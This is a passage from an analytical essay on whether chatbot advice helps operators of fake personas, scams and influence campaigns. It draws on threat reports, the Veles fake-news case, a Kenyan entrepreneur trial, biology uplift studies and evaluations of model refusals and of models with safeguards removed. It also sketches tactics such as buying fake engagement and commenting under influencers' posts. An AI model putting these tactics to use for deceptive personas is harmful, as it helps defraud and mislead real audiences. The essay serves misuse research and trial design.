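But cheap images don't fully explain the size of these audiences. Fifty of the Pages had changed their names, often from an entirely different subject, and some Pages had been stolen. One had belonged to a touring band and had about 9,400 followers. After somebody took it over and filled it with AI images, it gained more than 300,000 followers in a week, a jump that DiResta and Goldstein consider suspicious. Facebook was also showing people more posts from Pages they didn't follow, which rose from 8 percent of views in the main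 feed in mid-2021 to 24 percent in late 2023.

The study has no comparison group of similar Pages that used real photographs, so it can't show how many followers the AI images added. DiResta and Goldstein also found some of the Pages through Facebook's recommendations, which favour posts that are already popular.

Later research suggests that the opportunity lasted. Meta, which owns Facebook, had planned to start labelling AI images by May 2024, but that October the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) found no label on any image in its own sample from Facebook. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) compared AI-generated misleading posts on X with other misleading posts, using the explanations that users attach to them. The AI-generated posts came more often from small accounts and were significantly more likely to go viral, even though people found them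 less believable. These findings are more encouraging for a small operator who wants attention than for one who needs to be believed.

### More output and more effect

The main objection to this view is that producing more content does not necessarily have more effect. *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024) searched almost 15 million Twitter profile pictures and found 7,723 accounts with AI-generated faces. These accounts tended to have fewer followers and less engagement than accounts with real pictures, and a significant portion of them were created in bulk. Anthropic banned a French advertising agency's network that had published at least 8,913 articles, most of which drew little visible response.

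Defenders of the view can reply that ordinary people seem to gain from producing more with AI. Wu and colleagues estimated how much AI had contributed to 995,629 LinkedIn posts and followed 44,936 authors over time. Authors who increased their use of AI posted 10.7 percent more often and received 5.6 percent more engagement per post, or about 17 percent more in total. Among authors whose use barely changed, total engagement fell by about 4 percent. Most of the link between AI and engagement came from the greater length of AI-assisted posts, and length is something cheap labour can provide.

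The LinkedIn figures are only moderately reassuring. People who take up AI may also be trying harder to get noticed in other ways. They are mostly real professionals whose colleagues and clients already follow them, whereas a new persona starts with no followers.

Volume may also persuade through repetition. People are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Propagandists have long exploited this by posting one message from many accounts, but identical wording is easy to spot. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* examines the effect of having a model reword the message each time. Repetition works only if the same people see several versions, so it helps an operator who already has an audience much more than one who is still looking for an audience.

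A better reply is that cheap content lets an operator find out what works. Daepp and colleagues note that content farms can now test a wider variety of messages on different users. Suppose each new character or format has a 2 percent chance of catching on. An operator who makes ten attempts has an 18 percent chance of at least one success, and one who makes 50 has a 64 percent chance. A beginner would then learn by trial and error what, on the first view, a chatbot would explain.

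Besides written content, each new character needs an account and some time to attract followers, and a platform may close the account before the operator has learned anything. Without these limits, advice would be worth little, because the operator could simply try everything. If advice raised the chance of success from 2 to 10 percent, ten attempts would give a 65 percent chance of at least one success, about the same as 50 attempts without it. Needing fewer attempts would matter a great deal to someone with as little time as Sam had.

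## The view that audiences and distribution limit both

A third view is that most operators of fake personas lack people who will see the persona, pay attention to it and trust it. If only 200 people ever see a persona, a better plan and better posts can win over at most 200 people. On this view, advice and text were already easy to get long before chatbots, so making them even easier to get helps most operators little.

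If this view is right, operators with access to an audience should have done well before language models existed, and operators who have the models but no audience should do badly now.

### Veles before language models

In 2016, young people in Veles, a poor town in Macedonia, earned advertising money from websites full of American political stories, many of them false. *The Macedonian Teens Who Mastered Fake News* (Subramanian, 2017) describes an 18-year-old, under the pseudonym Boris, whose English was too weak to write the articles himself. He copied them from American sites and posted the links in Facebook groups for Trump supporters, using his own account and about 200 fake profiles he had bought for 10 to 50 cents each. From August to November his two sites earned nearly 16,000 dollars, in a country where the average salary was 371 dollars a month.

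Boris said he earned around 15 dollars per 1,000 page views, so he must have had about a million views in those months. He didn't need a language model to get them, because other people had already written the articles and the readers were already in the Facebook groups.

Original text had some value. OCCRP's *The Secret Players Behind Macedonia's Fake News Sites* (2018), which corrected the popular story of lone teenagers, reports that a lawyer called Trajche Arsov and his brother registered Veles's first American politics site in September 2015. Arsov hired American and British writers because Google required its advertising partners to publish original content, and one of them wrote at least 670 articles. A model could do that work today. But Arsov said everyone else in Veles plagiarised, and Boris still made money.

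People in the town could also buy advice. Mirko Ceselkoski, a self-taught marketing specialist, had taught more than 100 of them how to make money online. For *The Macedonian Fake News Industry and the 2016 US Election*, Hughes and Waismel-Manor interviewed residents in 2018 and paid 797 dollars to take his course. It covers choosing a narrow topic within a popular one, imitating successful competitors and testing advertisements on a small budget, which is much of what a beginner might now ask a chatbot. Ceselkoski told Subramanian that he never instructed his students to write fake stories.

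Ceselkoski's course is some evidence against this view, because people rarely save more than a month's wages for something they can easily get elsewhere. One young woman was saving up for the course and thought she needed 500 euros, in a town where the average wage was 380 dollars a month. It is less clear what students gained from it. Hughes and Waismel-Manor attribute much of the operators' skill to trial and error, and they didn't compare the earnings of Ceselkoski's students with those of people who simply copied their neighbours. The three operators they interviewed made about 1,000 euros a month on top of their other income, while locals said that six residents had made more than a million dollars in 2016. If this hearsay is even roughly right, people with the same articles to copy and similar advice had very different results.

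The way the business ended is better evidence for the view. Boris abandoned his sites after Google suspended their advertisements in November 2016. Facebook removed Arsov's pages, which had more than 2 million followers, in April 2018, and he told OCCRP that he could no longer work after that. Both men still had their articles and what they had learned about American conservatives, just as Sam still had Gemini after Instagram banned Emily Hart.

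### Six posts from one prompt

An operation that OpenAI named "Fish Food" came close to being an experiment. OpenAI had banned accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One user had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account.

| | Most-seen tweet | Least-seen tweet |
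|---|---|---|
| Views | Over 150,000 | 57 |
| Followers of the account | Over 600,000 | 827 |
| Views per 100 followers | About 25 | About 7 |

OpenAI concludes that the number of followers, rather than the use of AI, probably determined how many people saw each tweet. The figures mostly support this. The first tweet had at least 2,600 times as many views as the second, and its account had about 725 times as many followers. The difference in followers leaves a factor of between three and four unexplained. The larger account may have had more active followers, someone well known may have shared the tweet, or the tweet may have been better.

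This wasn't a real experiment, because the texts differed and nobody assigned them to accounts at random. OpenAI couldn't confirm how the texts got from ChatGPT to X, so someone may have saved the best one for the largest account. Because ChatGPT wrote all six, the comparison can't show whether a human writer would have done better or worse.

A more basic problem is that the comparison shows how much a post gains from an existing audience but not how to build one, which is where a beginner would want advice. An account with 600,000 followers may have gained them through years of well-chosen posts for a well-chosen audience. A new persona starts with even fewer followers than the smaller account, and its operator can at least learn from "Fish Food" that competent text won't make up for this.

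### Large campaigns that few people noticed

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy's review for Graphika covers nine campaigns that used AI, most of them Russian or Chinese. The material was typically poor, with broken text and stiff artificial presenters, and it seldom reached real people outside the campaigns' own networks.

One apparent exception is "Shadow Play", a group of at least 30 YouTube channels that praised China and collected 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy judge that it failed to win genuine engagement, because some videos had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts. That may be too harsh, since many people watch videos without commenting. They also note a disagreement over "CopyCop", a Russian operation that set up more than 200 websites in 2025. Its posts received minimal engagement, but VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors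 foreign digital interference, concluded that it had achieved very high visibility. The two assessments may differ because likes on the original posts don't measure how far the material spreads elsewhere.

The review can include only campaigns that investigators caught, and sloppy campaigns are easier to catch. Still, a large budget doesn't seem to guarantee an audience. In *The AI propaganda bots are here*, DiResta discusses a $2 million campaign by the Israeli firm STOIC that targeted members of the US Congress. Real people largely ignored it. DiResta distinguishes creating propaganda from distributing it, and argues that propaganda has little effect unless real people choose to pass it on.

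The best evidence about audiences comes from before chatbots. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) combined surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users with the posts that appeared in their feeds during the 2016 election campaign, in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran accounts posing as Americans, had plenty of personas and people to write for them.

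Most of the Russian campaign's accounts reached few people. One percent of them supplied 89 percent of the Russian content in people's feeds, so an average account in that group supplied about 800 times as much as an average account outside it. One percent of users received 70 percent of the exposures. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians, and the median user's feed contained none. By election day, 75 to 80 percent of the exposure came through retweets, as DiResta's argument would predict.

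Strong Republicans received about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents, so the accounts mainly reached people who already favoured Trump. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's opinions or votes. Their central estimate was a loss of 0.18 percentage points for Trump, with a 90 percent interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. The study is observational and covers only Twitter, so it can't rule out effects elsewhere. For a small operator, the gap between the top accounts and the rest is probably more informative than the result on votes, because even a professional organisation couldn't get most of its personas noticed.

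### Whether people want more of it

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, make the general argument that demand, not supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories are already free and abundant, yet the average internet user reads very few of them. Most of their readers belong to a small, very active group, often strong partisans or people who distrust institutions. Generative AI doesn't make other people want such stories or give anyone more time to read them.

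They apply similar reasoning to quality and personalisation. Improving a false story has little effect if most people never see it. Because reliable content is so much more common, AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content for misleading content to outweigh it. A personalised message still has to reach its target, and they regard the cost of reaching people, rather than of writing to them, as the bottleneck. In *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the 2024 elections and found that the large effects predicted from generative AI did not happen.

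This argument is persuasive about society as a whole, at least in the wealthy democracies that supply most of its evidence, but it is much weaker about any one operator. Boris's million page views were a negligible share of what Americans read in 2016, but he earned more than three years' average salary from them. Even if total attention is fixed, good advice can help one operator take readers from another, so that operator earns more while the public sees no more deception than before. The sceptics could therefore be right about elections even if the first view is right about a medical student's income.

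Simon, Altay and Mercier also set aside the possibility of chatbots forming relationships with many people and then misleading them, which they considered entirely speculative in 2023. The Chinese studio with more than 4,700 AI personas on its dating apps shows that this possibility is no longer entirely speculative.

### Fraud needs few victims

At Boris's rate of 15 dollars per 1,000 views, earning 3,000 dollars takes 200,000 page views. A fraudster can take that much from one person, and so can make a living from a very small audience. In an operation that OpenAI called "False Witness", fake law firms offered to recover money that people had lost in earlier scams. The scammers' messages suggest that individual victims lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI couldn't verify this.

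Scammers still have to find those few people. "Date Bait", a fake dating service in Indonesia, bought social media advertisements aimed at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. OpenAI thinks the advertisements were a major source of engagement, and that the scheme probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. These scammers could pay to reach more people, so reach was not a fixed limit, and choosing whom to target was part of their strategy. Trust is probably harder for a romance scammer to get than reach, since the victim has to keep believing through several rounds of payments.

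### Buying an audience

Fake popularity is also cheap. In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, a study for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) bought engagement for their own non-political posts on seven platforms. For 252 euros they received about 99,000 likes, comments, shares and views, which they traced to 30,011 fake accounts. At the prices they found, 10 euros would buy 156,000 views on X, about as many as the most successful tweet in "Fish Food" received. That tweet's count may therefore include fake views.

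Platforms are getting better at removing the fake accounts. Five weeks after the purchases, an average of 50.4 percent were gone, compared with 13 percent in the 2024 test. The remaining accounts don't buy subscriptions or vote. They could help indirectly, by making a persona look popular to real people or by raising its posts in the platform's rankings, but Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues didn't measure whether any real person followed.

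They also tested paid advertisements, placed through advertising accounts they had bought. The advertisements got 206,234 views for 130 euros, or about 0.63 euros per 1,000 views. A large share of these views presumably came from real people, since the platforms themselves distributed the advertisements. But the advertisements got only 200 likes, about one for every 1,000 views. They spent another 121 euros on 17,442 fake comments.

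The third view therefore needs revising. Anyone with a little money who is willing to break the rules can now reach many people, but holding their attention is still hard. Good advice on whom to target might have earned the same advertisements more than 200 likes.

### Choosing an audience that is easy to reach

The Veles operators learned that their reach depended partly on which audience they chose. Arsov tried liberal content before settling on conservatives, and told OCCRP that for every 100 conservative Facebook groups he could find only 10 liberal ones. Boris noticed that Trump's groups had far more members than Clinton's. He spent a week on false stories in favour of Bernie Sanders, Clinton's rival for the Democratic nomination, but gave up because Sanders's supporters wanted proof. Ceselkoski told Hughes and Waismel-Manor that some of his students had tried advertisements against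 both Trump and Clinton, and that the ones against Clinton spread further and earned more.

These operators reached the same conclusion a decade before Gemini did. Boris, much like Sam, explained it by saying that people on the left are harder to fool. Arsov instead found that conservatives had more groups, and that those groups were slower to remove his profiles. If he is right, conservatives were a good audience mainly because strangers could reach them easily. A chatbot that recommends targeting them would then be giving useful advice about distribution, even if its stated reasons concern money and loyalty.

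Defenders of the first view can fairly say that beginners get reach through advice, and ten times as many groups is a large advantage. But several people in Veles discovered this advantage themselves through easy experiments, and Boris's took a week. Advice would have saved them about a week, as it may have for Sam.

### Claims of better-made campaigns

Graphika's picture of crude mass production may already be out of date. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, by Two Six Technologies, reports that covert pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X halved their output between 2024 and 2026 and made their posts more carefully. Among the pro-Russian accounts, the share of original posts with images more than quadrupled, and the median number of languages used rose from two to six. More of these accounts also went silent for a long stretch each day, as a real person would while sleeping. The company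 thinks AI probably helped with the pictures and translations.

This claim comes from a contractor that sells this kind of analysis and benefits if fake accounts seem harder to detect. It lacks independent support. The closest thing to it is an analysis by Cyabra, which also sells detection, included in the report by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues. Cyabra found that newer fake accounts spend less time promoting each other and more time commenting under popular posts by journalists and influencers, in language that fits the conversation.

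Even by the contractor's own figures, better posts didn't attract an audience. The typical account received one like, share or other response for every 3 to 50 posts. About 15 pro-Russian accounts a year, out of thousands, were exceptions. They had tens of thousands of followers and averaged 17 to 22 responses per post, though Two Six Technologies adds that some of those responses came from other fake accounts.

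The tactic Cyabra describes may be more useful to a small operator. A comment under a famous journalist's post can reach the journalist's audience, so the persona needs no followers of its own. A model can write a suitable comment in seconds, and if it also suggested where to post the comment, that would be strategic advice. Cyabra doesn't report how many readers of such comments go on to follow the persona or believe it.

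## Would the operator have done as well without the advice?

If the first of the three views is right, a beginner would earn much less without the chatbot's advice. If the second is right, the loss would be small as long as the chatbot still wrote the posts. If the third is right, the loss would be small even if the chatbot stopped writing the posts, because few people were going to see the persona. A randomised trial that gave advice to some operators of fake personas and withheld it from others could settle much of the disagreement.

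Nobody seems to have published a trial comparing operators who get a language model's advice with operators who don't, for scams or for influence campaigns. The closest research on deception leaves out the operator's decisions. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tests whether language models will run a marketplace scam themselves, in scenarios that involve no people. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) compares human and AI partners in conversations modelled on romance scams, but both followed the same seven-day agenda, so neither had to work out a strategy.

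The best substitute for direct evidence is research on legal small businesses. Like an operator of fake personas, someone who sells chickens or runs a car wash has to decide whom to sell to, what to offer and how to get noticed. Researchers can ethically give some of these business owners an AI adviser and measure the effect on their income.

### A trial with Kenyan entrepreneurs

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, ran the most informative trial of this kind. They recruited 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses through Facebook advertisements in 2023. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Most made $15 to $340 a month in profit.

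Half of the owners, chosen at random, got free access to a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp. It answered each question with three to five suggestions, and an owner could type a number to get more detail on one. Otis and colleagues had given it instructions about Kenyan conditions, so that it would suggest informal savings groups instead of venture capital funds to an owner who needed capital.

The other half, the control group, received business guides from the International Labour Organization, to control for the possibility that any offer of help makes people think harder about their business. The guides made little difference, since only one of the 640 owners mentioned them when describing what had changed. Few in the control group are likely to have had an AI adviser of their own, because 80 percent of the participants had never used a generative AI tool, according to MIT Sloan Management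 Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*.

Otis and colleagues surveyed the owners four times over the next two months and combined revenue and profit into one index. They measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much results vary between businesses. They had also planned in advance to compare owners whose businesses had been doing better than the median with those doing worse.

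| Owners | Effect of the assistant, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval | Approximate change in revenue or profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | None detectable |
| Weaker half | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | 8% fall |
| Stronger half | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | 15% rise |

The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gives slightly different figures, with a fall of nearly 10 percent for the weaker half and a possible rise of over 15 percent for the stronger half. In both versions the average effect is indistinguishable from zero. The gain among stronger owners is less well established than the loss among weaker ones, because its interval includes zero.

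In Kenya, having an adviser left the people who most needed good advice worse off. This is evidence against the first view, which predicts that advice helps most where people lack experience.

### Why weaker owners may have lost money

Otis and colleagues found almost no difference in what the two groups asked. Weaker owners sent 18.6 messages on average and stronger owners 15.5, on much the same topics. A program that predicted an owner's group from their questions was right 49.2 percent of the time, no better than chance. The two groups also received similar advice.

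The average owner received about 24 suggestions, and the groups differed in which ones they followed. Stronger owners tended to act on specific suggestions, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet café. Weaker owners were more likely to cut prices or spend on advertising, both of which lose money unless they bring in enough extra customers. Among weaker owners without the assistant, 39 percent mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes, and access to the assistant raised that share by 11.8 percentage points. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that "you need expertise as a complement to AI access."

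This explanation is plausible, but it comes from exploratory analysis of what owners wrote. It also seems unlikely to account for the whole average fall of 8 percent, because the extra 11.8 percent of owners who turned to discounts or advertising would each have had to lose about two thirds of their income. Perhaps owners who would have offered discounts anyway offered bigger ones, or followed other bad suggestions that the analysis didn't detect.

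### Trials that point the other way

Defenders of the first view can cite an experiment by Chen and Chan, described in *Harnessing Abundance* (2026), that compared advice with content. Experts and non-experts wrote advertisements without AI, with a language model that drafted the text, or with one that only commented on what they had written. Non-experts who received comments wrote significantly better advertisements than those without AI, and caught up with the experts. Experts who started from the model's draft did worse than those without AI, apparently because they stuck too closely to its generic ideas.

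The two results are compatible because the tasks were different. Chen and Chan's participants got comments on one advertisement, while the Kenyan owners had to choose from two dozen ideas about every part of a business. Running a fake persona involves both kinds of task. A beginner would probably write a better caption after a chatbot criticized it, but a beginner who asks what to do next gets a list and has to know which item on it is any good. Chen and Chan also measured the quality of the advertisements, not whether anyone bought anything.

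The same weakness affects *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), in which some students practised business skills with an AI tool called Vantage. The 36 who used it scored 67.6 percent on their final business plans, compared with 60.5 percent for the 16 who didn't. The difference was only just statistically significant, and a better plan may not earn more money.

*Mapping AI into Production* does report revenue, from an experiment with 515 startups. Some of them learned how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Those startups found 44 percent more uses for AI, were 18 percent more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the rest. But the experiment tested advice about using AI rather than advice from AI. The equivalent for an operator of fake personas would be something like Mirko Ceselkoski's marketing course in Veles,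 updated to cover chatbots. The gains were also largest among the most successful firms, so the typical firm gained less than the average.

The evidence on earnings is stronger for content than for advice. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports randomised experiments in which an online retailer added AI to seven parts of its business, such as product descriptions and customer service. The effect on sales ranged from nothing to an increase of 16.3 percent. But one experiment alone involved nearly 4.8 million consumers, and a beginner with a new persona lacks an audience of that size.

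Advice might also matter by persuading people to start. *How Founder Expertise Shapes the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Cao and Bhatia, 2025) compared categories of digital ventures that use generative AI to different degrees, before and after it became widely available. According to *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review of the field, the study found that AI encouraged people to launch ventures, especially those without management experience or advanced business education.

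Starting a venture is much easier than making it profitable, but with fraud, the number of people who try matters a great deal. If a chatbot's encouragement leads ten more beginners to create fake personas and one of them succeeds, the encouragement has caused harm even if it adds nothing to existing operators' income. Otis and colleagues couldn't have detected this effect because they recruited only people who already had a business.

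More evidence is coming from *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson et al., 2026), a registered trial with entrepreneurs in Kampala. Half of them get an AI mentor designed to help them understand customers and stimulate demand, which is closer to the problem of choosing an audience than most business advice is.

### From shopkeepers to fraudsters

Fraudsters probably also find it hard to choose among plausible suggestions. A chatbot can propose a dozen characters and audiences for a fake persona that all seem sensible, and the operator has to pick one before knowing how strangers will react. The medical student behind the Emily Hart persona had earned little from his earlier ventures, so he would have counted as a weak performer in the Kenyan study, but he understood American politics well enough to recognise a good suggestion. Knowledge of the audience may therefore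 be a better guide than previous income to who can use advice.

Bad advice does less damage to the operator of a fake persona than to a Kenyan shopkeeper. A shopkeeper who follows it sells real stock too cheaply or pays for advertisements that don't work, while the operator mostly loses time and can delete the character and start another. Even a mediocre adviser can therefore be useful to the operator, who keeps the occasional good idea and abandons the rest.

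Advice that doubles a fake persona's audience also makes a moderator or journalist more likely to notice it, which can ruin a fraudster. Honest shops nearly always benefit from attention, so in an experiment with legal businesses, a larger audience would appear purely as a gain.

The trial used GPT-4, which is now a very old model, and most of the owners were using a chatbot for the first time. A current model would give better suggestions, and might ask more about the business first. If weaker owners did worse because they chose badly from a long list of suggestions, a model that ranked the list well could prevent much of the harm. So the trial is good evidence that access to advice doesn't automatically help beginners, but much weaker evidence that advice from current models harms them.

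### How biologists measure uplift

Biology researchers have tested this question more thoroughly than fraud researchers, because they worry that chatbots could help untrained people make dangerous pathogens. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and had them attempt a series of tasks over eight weeks. Both groups could use the internet, but one had AI tools blocked while the other could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Four of the 77 people with the models completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent).

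*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison using problems that people solve at a computer, and got a very different result. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Participants in both studies had models from roughly the same period, so the most likely reason for the difference is the tasks. A model can supply the knowledge needed to answer a question about cells, but keeping cells alive also takes practice.

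Fraud with a fake persona falls between the two. The operator works entirely at a computer, but success depends on how strangers behave, so a trial that had experts grade written plans for a persona would probably find much more uplift than one that measured income. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often did better alone than the novices using them, so people can fail to benefit from a model's knowledge. The Kenyan owners may have failed to benefit in the same way.

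A fraud trial could copy several features of this research. The comparison group should have a search engine, as it did in both studies, and the graders shouldn't know who had the chatbot. Hong and colleagues did this by having two coordinators, who took no part in grading, collect all the samples and mix them together.

A trial should also record progress, because counting only money could miss advice that helps beginners get partway. In the study by Hong and colleagues, people with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, even though no more of them finished than people without models. For a fake persona, the steps might be settling on an audience, gaining a hundred followers, receiving a first message and receiving a first payment.

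In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon studied chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They separately measured how much a model helps people make a plan from nothing and how much it helps them improve a plan they already have. Similarly, a beginner with no idea for a persona and one whose persona is failing ask for different kinds of advice, and a chatbot might be good at giving only one kind. Gupta and colleagues also argue that researchers should decide in advance how large a difference would matter.

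Hong and colleagues also show how easily such a trial can turn out too small. They expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group to finish, but hardly anyone did. They later calculated that, with so few completions, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Most new personas presumably fail too, so a fraud trial would run the same risk.

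### A trial that deceives nobody

An ethical trial can't let participants defraud real people, but it can have them do similar work with a simulated audience. Suppose researchers recruit people with no marketing experience to run fictional characters for four weeks on a closed imitation of a social media site. Participants try to sell subscriptions to software that simulates the audience and pays in points, and they receive a small cash bonus for the points they earn. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) similarly uses a simulated video platform to test whether AI guidance on what to post, and when, improves creators' engagement and income.

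The researchers would assign participants at random to five groups.

| Group | Search engine | AI advice | AI-written content |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | No | No | No |
| Search only | Yes | No | No |
| Advice only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Content only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The gap between "advice only" and "search only" is the uplift from advice on its own. But almost anyone can now get a chatbot to write posts, so comparing "both" with "content only" is closer to a real operator's situation. If advice helps people more when they also have AI-written content, perhaps because they can try more of the suggestions, the second gap will be larger than the first. J-PAL, a research network that runs trials on poverty, plans to separate the parts of an assistant in a similar way in its *AI Saathi* pilot, which will assign 200 women in Pakistan to business advice, emotional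 support, both or neither.

To keep advice separate from content, the advising assistant could discuss audiences, characters and problems but would write nothing that a participant could post. The writing assistant would write each post only after the participant had named its audience and point, since otherwise the assistant would be making some of the choices.

The main outcome would be points earned. The researchers would also record how many simulated users saw the character, what share of them paid, how much each paid and how many hours the participant worked. They could then tell whether the advice helped participants reach more people, find people more willing to pay, or only save time.

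The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth detecting and on how much earnings vary. Suppose people with only a search engine earn 400 points on average, with a standard deviation of 400, and the researchers want to detect a gain of 100 points. The usual formula for the size of each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (400 ÷ 100)² ≈ 251

The figure 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting the gain if it is real. Five groups of 251 make 1,255 people, about twice as many as in the Kenyan trial.

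The estimate of 251 people per group may be optimistic, because earnings from personas are probably very uneven. If the standard deviation were 1,200 points, each group would need nine times as many people, or about 2,260. A practice round before the trial would help, since researchers could then adjust for differences in ability. If practice scores had a correlation of 0.7 with final scores, the 251 would fall to about 128. Testing whether beginners gain 100 points more than experienced marketers would take four times as many people as detecting an overall gain of 100 points, or about 1,000 in each of the five groups, assuming equal numbers of beginners and marketers.

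The simulated audience is the weakest part of this design. If similar language models advised the participants and played the audience, they would share assumptions about what, say, retired men like, and the advice would seem better than it is. Using a different company's model for the audience may not fix this, because models from different companies are trained on much the same text. It would be safer to show a sample of the characters to paid volunteers, who are told the characters are invented, and check that they prefer the same ones as the simulated audience.

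A simulation could also show what happens when most people get the same advice. The researchers could run several copies of the platform, advising a tenth of the participants on one copy and nine tenths on another. A trial that advised only a few people would miss the crowding that occurs when many operators move into the same niche, so it would overstate how much advice helps once it is common.

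### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

Refusals are a second, rougher test of what advice adds, because they show what operators do when a model won't give it. In October 2025, a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister that month. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. OpenAI says ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

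The campaign did badly. OpenAI found YouTube videos with no more than four views, posts on X that typically drew no response, and memes on the Japanese art site Pixiv, the most popular of which had 108 views. According to the user's own report, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

The failure can't be credited to the refusal, because nobody knows how the campaign would have done with ChatGPT's advice. The user hardly needed a strategist, having supplied a six-part plan. The status report followed that plan closely, leaving out only the part about Inner Mongolia. The wider organisation had at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and ran Chinese AI models on its own computers. The loss of its accounts is a simpler explanation for the tiny audience, as the third view would predict.

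One sign that the operators could have used ChatGPT's help is their first hashtag, which called Takaichi a "right-wing symbiont" in awkward Japanese. ChatGPT could have corrected it in seconds. A more natural version appeared in November, but OpenAI found no significant engagement with posts under either version, so better Japanese doesn't seem to have made much difference.

A small operator has no such staff and might give up after a refusal. This case can't show how often that happens, because OpenAI learned of the campaign only when the user came back, and people who give up leave nothing for investigators to find.

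### Refusing ordinary marketing advice

OpenAI's policies prohibit using its tools' output for fraud or scams. Anthropic treats covert influence operations as misuse and banned the Kenyan operator for that reason. Google's response to the Emily Hart story was more about political neutrality than deception.

Applying a rule against fraud requires knowing what the user intends, but a chatbot usually receives only the question. A magazine, charity or gym might reasonably ask which age group spends most on subscriptions, and a novelist or advertiser might ask what sort of character would appeal to conservatives. The answers would be just as useful to a fraudster.

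Even a very good filter would do badly at refusing only fraudsters. Suppose one in 10,000 questions about audiences comes from someone planning persona fraud, and a filter catches 90 percent of these while wrongly refusing 1 percent of honest questions. In a million questions, it would stop 90 of the 100 fraudulent ones and refuse 9,999 honest ones, or about 111 honest questions for every fraudulent one it stops.

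The best test of what models withhold when they refuse is in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, by Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute. They asked 14 models about romance scams, impersonation of executives and identity theft, and graded more than 20,000 responses. On a six-point scale of how usable the answer was in a crime, 88.5 percent scored one or two, meaning the model refused or gave generic information. On a similar scale for information, 67.5 percent offered nothing beyond what a basic web search would find. Models gave more help when the wording didn't reveal a criminal purpose, as one would expect if they can't distinguish fraudsters from marketers.

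Makers or users had removed the safeguards from two of the 14 models. These two produced ready-to-use material in 22.5 percent of responses, compared with 5.6 percent for all 14. They gave detailed guidance of a kind normally found only in specialist communities in 10.7 percent of responses, compared with 7.5 percent for all 14. So removing the safeguards released much more ready-to-use material but not much more specialist knowledge. This supports the second view only moderately, because the two altered models were small and may have contained less knowledge to begin with. Mai and colleagues also relied on experts' estimates of what a web search would find instead of running the searches, and they recommend that future tests include people.

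Even when a chatbot's refusal works, the operator loses only the difference between its help and the next best source's. If ChatGPT's advice would add 100 dollars a month to an operator's income and a freely available model's advice would add 90, a refusal by ChatGPT would reduce the operator's income by 10 dollars a month, and the operator would have to spend time switching. Victims would save much more if every good model refused, but that is unlikely because people can run some models on their own computers.

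Developers have a better chance of catching operators who ask for content rather than advice, because requests for content often reveal the deception. Few honest businesses need 50 posts that look like the opinions of different people, as the Kenyan operator did. An operator who only asks which voters are most loyal, then writes the posts without the model, gives a developer almost nothing to act on.

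## Does targeting make a message more persuasive?

A chatbot that advises someone on a fake persona is likely to recommend tailoring it to an audience, as Gemini did when it suggested aiming Emily Hart at conservatives. Campaigners call this microtargeting, which means choosing or writing a message for a person or group based on data about them. It became notorious after the 2016 American election, when the public learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had used the Facebook data of 50 million voters to target political advertisements.

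The firm probably exaggerated its success, but researchers have been testing the idea since. Most of their experiments suggest that tailoring a message makes it little or no more persuasive to people who are already reading it. A new persona first has to get people to read its posts.

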